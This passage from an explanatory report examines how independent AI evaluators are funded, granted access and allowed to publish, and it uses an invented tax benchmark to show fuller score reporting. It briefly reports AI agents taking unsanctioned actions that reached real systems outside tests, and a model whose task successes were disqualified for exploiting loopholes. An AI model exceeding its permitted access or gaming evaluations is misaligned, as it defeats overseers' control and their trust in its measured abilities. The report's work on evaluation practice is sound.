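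The dismissals came too late to affect METR's August report, but they could affect later ones. An evaluator who asks why a log is missing two hours of activity needs an employee who is willing to explain. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the three researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is the impression of people who no longer work at OpenAI. METR could test it by checking whether OpenAI's staff now take longer to answer its questions or refer more of them to lawyers.

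### What a bad result costs an evaluator

An evaluator that relies on voluntary access has a reason to be lenient with providers even if none threatens it. Suppose an institute expects to test 20 more models from a provider, and publishing a damaging report would raise the chance of losing that access by 10 percentage points. Publishing would then lose the institute two future tests on average. A warning about a serious danger is easily worth that loss, but a finding that one model is slightly worse than its rivals may not be. The pressure therefore probably affects minor bad results more than alarming ones.

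The British institute has published results that are unfavourable to its partners. In 122 test runs in late July 2026, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some of the agents reached real systems outside the tests, although the institute found no resulting harm.

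This is good evidence that providers do not have a veto over everything the institute publishes. It is weaker evidence about tests before release, because the US government had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 more than two weeks earlier. Outsiders also can't see reports that the institute decided not to publish. If it disclosed how many models it tested each year and how many of those tests led to a public report, readers could at least see how much was missing.

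The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law on testing before release. A law would make it much harder for a provider to retaliate by withdrawing its models. But a company that now volunteers its internal tools and the details of its safeguards might then hand over only what the law required, and the institute might find fewer weaknesses.

A right to test models would not give the institute a right to publish the results. The American center stopped publishing even though providers were still agreeing to tests. A British minister could also hold back a report that embarrassed a company whose help the government wanted with public services.

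## Proposed rules for independence and for publishing results

A right to publish is of little use if a benchmark doesn't measure what its name suggests. In an Oxford-led review of 445 language model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues examined how well researchers guard against this problem. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini cut them to 522, and human reviewers rejected another 77. Then 29 experts coded each remaining paper using the same list of questions about what the developers meant to measure, which tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they concluded from the scores.

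About 22% of the papers did not define the quality they set out to measure. In the other papers, 48% of the definitions were contested, usually because people use words such as "harmlessness" in several ways. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and 53% gave evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

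These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers separately coded 46 of the papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean they gave the same answer about 76% of the time. With errors on that scale, the true share of papers that used statistics could differ from 16% by several points, but it is very unlikely to be a majority. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Joint benchmarks may be better or worse than this sample.

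Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers:

1. Define the quality precisely and say what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure only that quality.
3. Choose test items that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the weaknesses of any reused data.
5. Check for contamination and keep a holdout set.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score.
7. Analyse the models' errors.
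8. Justify the claim that the test measures the intended quality.

The pylint task in SWE-bench Verified breaks the rule about measuring only one quality, because it also tests whether a model can guess a function name. Bean and colleagues illustrate the need for representative items with AIME, a mathematics exam. Students take it without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score does not predict how a model will handle large numbers.

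The recommendations come with a checklist, which developers can publish as an appendix with a reason for each item they skip. Readers could then see the gaps, but nobody checks the answers.

### What published scores leave out

Even a well-designed test is hard to interpret if the report omits how it was run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the randomness setting. Some of the missing settings may appear in documents outside the database.

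Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different settings may explain these gaps, but readers can't check that when the settings aren't reported.

### Who wrote the proposals, and whether they bind anyone

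The international network of government institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 to agree on how to test models. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. The members left five questions open, including what information to share and how flexible report templates should be. NIST (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said CAISI would continue to advocate for US interests in the discussions.

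In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed this with detailed guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance builds on CAISI's draft for language-model benchmarks, released in January. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes that draft as a set of voluntary practices. The draft is for both independent evaluators and providers that test their own models, so following it does not make a test independent.

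The industry's proposals are also voluntary. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI companies, published a report on outside assessments of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It describes what member companies do or have considered doing, but sets no requirements, including on uncertainty or funding. In May 2026 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommended what evaluators should include in their reports.

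*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) makes the strictest proposals on independence. Its authors come from universities, nonprofits and companies, and do not all endorse every claim. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Transluce and Epoch AI. These organisations could gain work or influence if auditing spreads, though the proposals would restrict how such organisations earn money.

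None of these documents has the force of law, but a contract can make similar rules binding. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce and six other organisations founded in December 2025, has written a standard for this purpose, AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to regulation. It is voluntary, and Meta had not signed it as of January 2026, but signing helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models unless they can't find qualified assessors.

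### Reporting the conditions of a test

The network, OpenAI and the auditing paper emphasise different things:

| | International Network (July 2026) | OpenAI | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Report standard errors or intervals | Say if a score is only a lower limit | State the level of assurance and any reservations |
| Model version and test conditions | Record the version, host, prompts, settings and code | Describe the model, tools, safeguards and budget | Check that the tested system matches the one in use |
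| Funding | No rule | No rule | Disclose financial ties and avoid dependence on one client |
| Access | No rule | Offers records of the model's reasoning where evaluators need them | Give auditors non-public information, and report refusals |
| Review by the company | No rule | No rule | Let it correct errors, and record its objections |
| Withheld results | Record settings that were tried and dropped | Allows omissions for security or confidentiality | Explain exclusions and publish a summary or redacted report |

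OpenAI gives good evidence that test conditions affect scores. When UK AISI raised an agent's budget on simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Reporting only the score at 10 million tokens would have made the model look less dangerous than it was.

Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a loophole, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that reports explain such corrections.

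OpenAI suggests its own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a possible common setup for comparing coding agents from different companies. Outsiders can inspect the code, but OpenAI's models may have been trained more with it than rival models, which could give them an advantage even if every model gets the same tools. An evaluator could check this by repeating the comparison with a rival company's program.

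The network's guidance is stronger on selection. Evaluators who try 20 prompts and report the best score benefit from luck, much like a provider that publishes the best of 20 private variants. The network therefore advises them to adjust prompts and settings on one part of a test, typically 70% to 80% of the questions, and to calculate the final score on the rest. This advice does not cover model variants that a provider discards, so Arena could follow it and still share those variants' scores only with the provider.

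Splitting a test this way makes the final score less precise. If a test has 500 questions and the evaluator keeps 20% for the final score, that score is based on only 100 questions. If a model answers 83 of them correctly, the 95% interval for its score is 74% to 89%, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*. The Canadian government department ISED published this advice from Canada's AI safety institute.

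According to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI's draft likewise recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors. It also advises evaluators not to make claims beyond what a benchmark covers.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends going further than the draft by running every task several times and publishing how much the results vary, because an average score hides how consistently an AI agent performs. Suppose two agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks. If one fails the same 30 every time, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails a different 30 on each run, its owner has to check everything. The Princeton researchers used five runs in their own study of 14 models, which raises the cost of testing about fivefold.

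### Payment, access and the company's right to comment

Brundage and colleagues argue that paying an auditor the same amount for good and bad results is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still fear losing the next contract. They want audit firms to avoid depending heavily on any single client. In other industries, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

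Such a limit would be hard to meet in AI. An evaluator whose income came equally from six leading AI companies would get about 17% from each, which is above both levels. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors may need other clients. They also want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit to disclose any they hold. A complete ban on shareholders could exclude too many experts, since people who have worked for AI companies often own shares in them.

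Auditors should also keep audits strictly separate from consulting. Arena would struggle to comply, because it sells private analysis to the providers it ranks in public. Public registers of conflicts of interest would be an easier first step. Epoch has promised to tell future FrontierMath contributors about funding and access, but a public register would also inform people who read the results.

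Independent evaluators can still miss problems if they have too little information. The auditing paper distinguishes four levels of assurance, and the higher levels require more non-public information, such as training records and interviews with staff. The lowest level matches the best current practice, while the top two are not yet feasible. Stating an evaluation's level would help readers distinguish a week of questions through a public API from a long investigation inside the company.

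Readers cannot tell from the label "third-party assessment" whether an assessment was independent. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for work by outsiders who check the company's own tests, choose their own methods, or supply extra staff or expertise. A company that hires two biologists to help its own team has therefore obtained a third-party assessment, but not an independent check.

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise on reviewing draft reports. The company may correct factual errors and add evidence, and the auditor records the company's comments. Where appropriate, the published report includes the company's objections and the auditor's replies. An independent arbitrator can settle disputes that would otherwise delay the report. A company could still cause delay by sending hundreds of minor corrections, unless the auditor set a deadline for comments.

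### How much evaluators should publish

Canada's institute wants evaluators to be open by default, including about their relationship with the model's provider. ISED would have them withhold hazardous data, methods for getting around safeguards, and test items that providers could train on. Evaluators can still describe how they built and checked a secret test, and publish a few artificial examples. They can send the full details of a weakness to the provider or a government institute to help fix it.

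Outsiders find things that evaluators miss, which is a reason to publish more. When the Princeton researchers studied full records of AI agents on a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The final scores would not have revealed this. The researchers therefore support releasing such records, and CAISI's draft describes doing so as an emerging practice. But the records usually contain the test questions, so publishing them all would reveal the test. Evaluators could instead publish a random sample and retire the questions in it.

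Brundage and colleagues think public reports can never be enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some information secret and outsiders may need expert help to interpret the rest. They propose that auditors read everything and publish a summary or a redacted report. In one precedent, METR read an unredacted version of a safety document from Anthropic and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. This protects secrets better than full publication, but readers have to trust the auditor, so the auditor's independence matters more when it publishes less.

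Evaluators also disagree about how many test questions to withhold. ISED argues for withholding a large proportion, because a provider can use published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. This is the main reason to withhold more, since a larger holdout set makes contamination only slightly easier to detect. Suppose a model scores about 83% on a test with 500 questions. If the evaluator withholds 100, the model has to score about 8 points higher on the public questions than on the withheld ones before a 95% interval excludes chance. Withholding 250 reduces that gap to about 7 points.

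*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a proposal on an online forum, proposes that AI companies give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would keep the questions secret, run the tests on models from many companies and publish the results. NIST's programme for testing models on unseen data works in a similar way. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST has warned against reading too much into early results, because the programme will start with few datasets and tasks.

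Both arrangements keep test items secret without hiding scores. The reasons for withholding a question about a pathogen seldom apply to a model's score on such questions. Publishing a score could occasionally do harm, for instance by showing criminals which chatbot has the weakest safeguards, but a short delay for repairs would reduce that risk.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Limiting how much an evaluator can earn from one client makes it less dependent on that client, but companies can still choose who evaluates them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund that would choose and pay the evaluators. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion.

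Koivula and Tlaie compare the present situation to the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while earning millions from consulting for the company. Under their plan, an independent nonprofit would run a fund, and evaluators would move to another company after a set period.

One objection is that the industry would still control the money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies under assessment, to bring the founders together and make the first payment. Industry would also help decide who qualifies as an evaluator. Companies that appoint an independent administrator may be able to replace it later, unless the fund's rules prevent this.

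A fund would weaken the pressure from any one company without removing it. Suppose an evaluator earns $4 million a year, half of it from one provider. If that provider leaves after a bad report, the evaluator loses $2 million. Suppose instead that five companies pay equal amounts into a fund that covers the evaluator's whole budget. If one company withdraws and the fund cuts every grant equally, the evaluator loses $0.8 million. But all the other evaluators also lose a fifth of their grants, including those that have never tested that company's models, so a threat to withdraw could put pressure on the whole field.

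Long, binding commitments would make a company's threat to withdraw from the fund less credible. The fund could also publish its reasons for rejecting evaluators and assign the qualified ones to companies at random. These measures would help against a single company that wants a friendly evaluator, but less where all the companies want the same thing, such as a narrow definition of harm. People with no ties to the industry would therefore need a majority on the fund's board. A compulsory levy would stop companies from withdrawing, but it would give more influence to governments, which may want favours from the same companies.

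A voluntary fund can't make a provider hand over a model. Koivula and Tlaie want to penalise companies that retaliate against evaluators, but the fund would have few ways to do so. Expelling a company would end both its contributions and the assessments of its models.

Despite these weaknesses, a fund with an independent board would probably be better than direct payment, because no company could choose its own evaluator or end that evaluator's contract. The fund would do little to make Arena more independent unless Arena also stopped selling private evaluations to the same providers. Brundage and colleagues want to see progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026.

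### An announcement before and after

*EvalCards* (2025) argues that reporting test results "is not a marketing exercise" but a core part of releasing a model responsibly. Suppose an invented provider, Larch AI, helped to build the tax test with the law faculty and the tax office, and makes this announcement:

> Larch 3 is now the world's best tax adviser. It took first place on TaxBench with 91%, ahead of Tern 2 with 88%.

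Both scores are correct. The version below combines the network's rules on testing, OpenAI's on test conditions, the auditing paper's on independence, and payment from a common fund:

> Larch 3 and Tern 2 performed about equally well on TaxBench. On 100 questions that neither provider had seen, Larch 3 scored 86% (95% interval: 78% to 91%) and Tern 2 scored 88% (80% to 93%). TaxBench covers tax rates and thresholds for 2026. It does not test whether a model notices missing facts about a client, so it does not measure the quality of tax advice as a whole. The law faculty registered its method on 2 November 2026 and tested both models on 9 November. It used the versions that customers can buy, with high reasoning effort, normal safeguards and no internet access. It asked each question five times and counted a model as correct if at least three answers were right. Larch 3 got all five right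 on 74 questions and refused two, which count as wrong. Testing it cost $0.40 per question. Before the release, Larch AI tested five versions on the 400 public questions. They scored 88%, 89%, 90%, 90% and 92%, and Larch AI released the highest-scoring one. Its lower score on the unseen questions could be due to chance, to this selection or to contamination. A fund chose the faculty and paid it a fixed fee. Larch AI provides a fifth of the fund's money and helped to design TaxBench. Nobody who ran the test owns shares in either provider. Larch AI read a draft and requested three changes. The faculty corrected one setting and rejected the other two requests. The full report gives these requests, the faculty's replies, the version numbers, prompts and token limits, and the result for every question. The faculty is withholding the text of the 100 questions so that providers cannot train on them,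 but an independent tax lawyer has checked the answers.

Larch 3 loses first place under the network's rule, which excludes public questions from the final score. Its 91% score combined the unseen questions with 400 public ones that Larch AI had used to choose a version of the model. On the public questions alone, Larch 3 led by 92% to 88%.

Publishing the result for every question also lets readers compare two models better than they could from two separate intervals. Suppose Larch 3 correctly answered seven of the unseen questions that Tern 2 missed, and Tern 2 correctly answered nine that Larch 3 missed. The 95% interval for the difference then runs from about 10 points in Tern 2's favour to 6 points in Larch 3's. Because this interval includes zero, supporting the claim to first place would require more questions.

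The new version is far longer, but an advertisement could use its first paragraph and link to the rest. A provider has little reason to do even that while its rivals advertise their highest numbers. A leaderboard's operator could change this by requiring the full statement from every provider it lists, much as MLCommons already restricts how providers may advertise their AILuminate grades.
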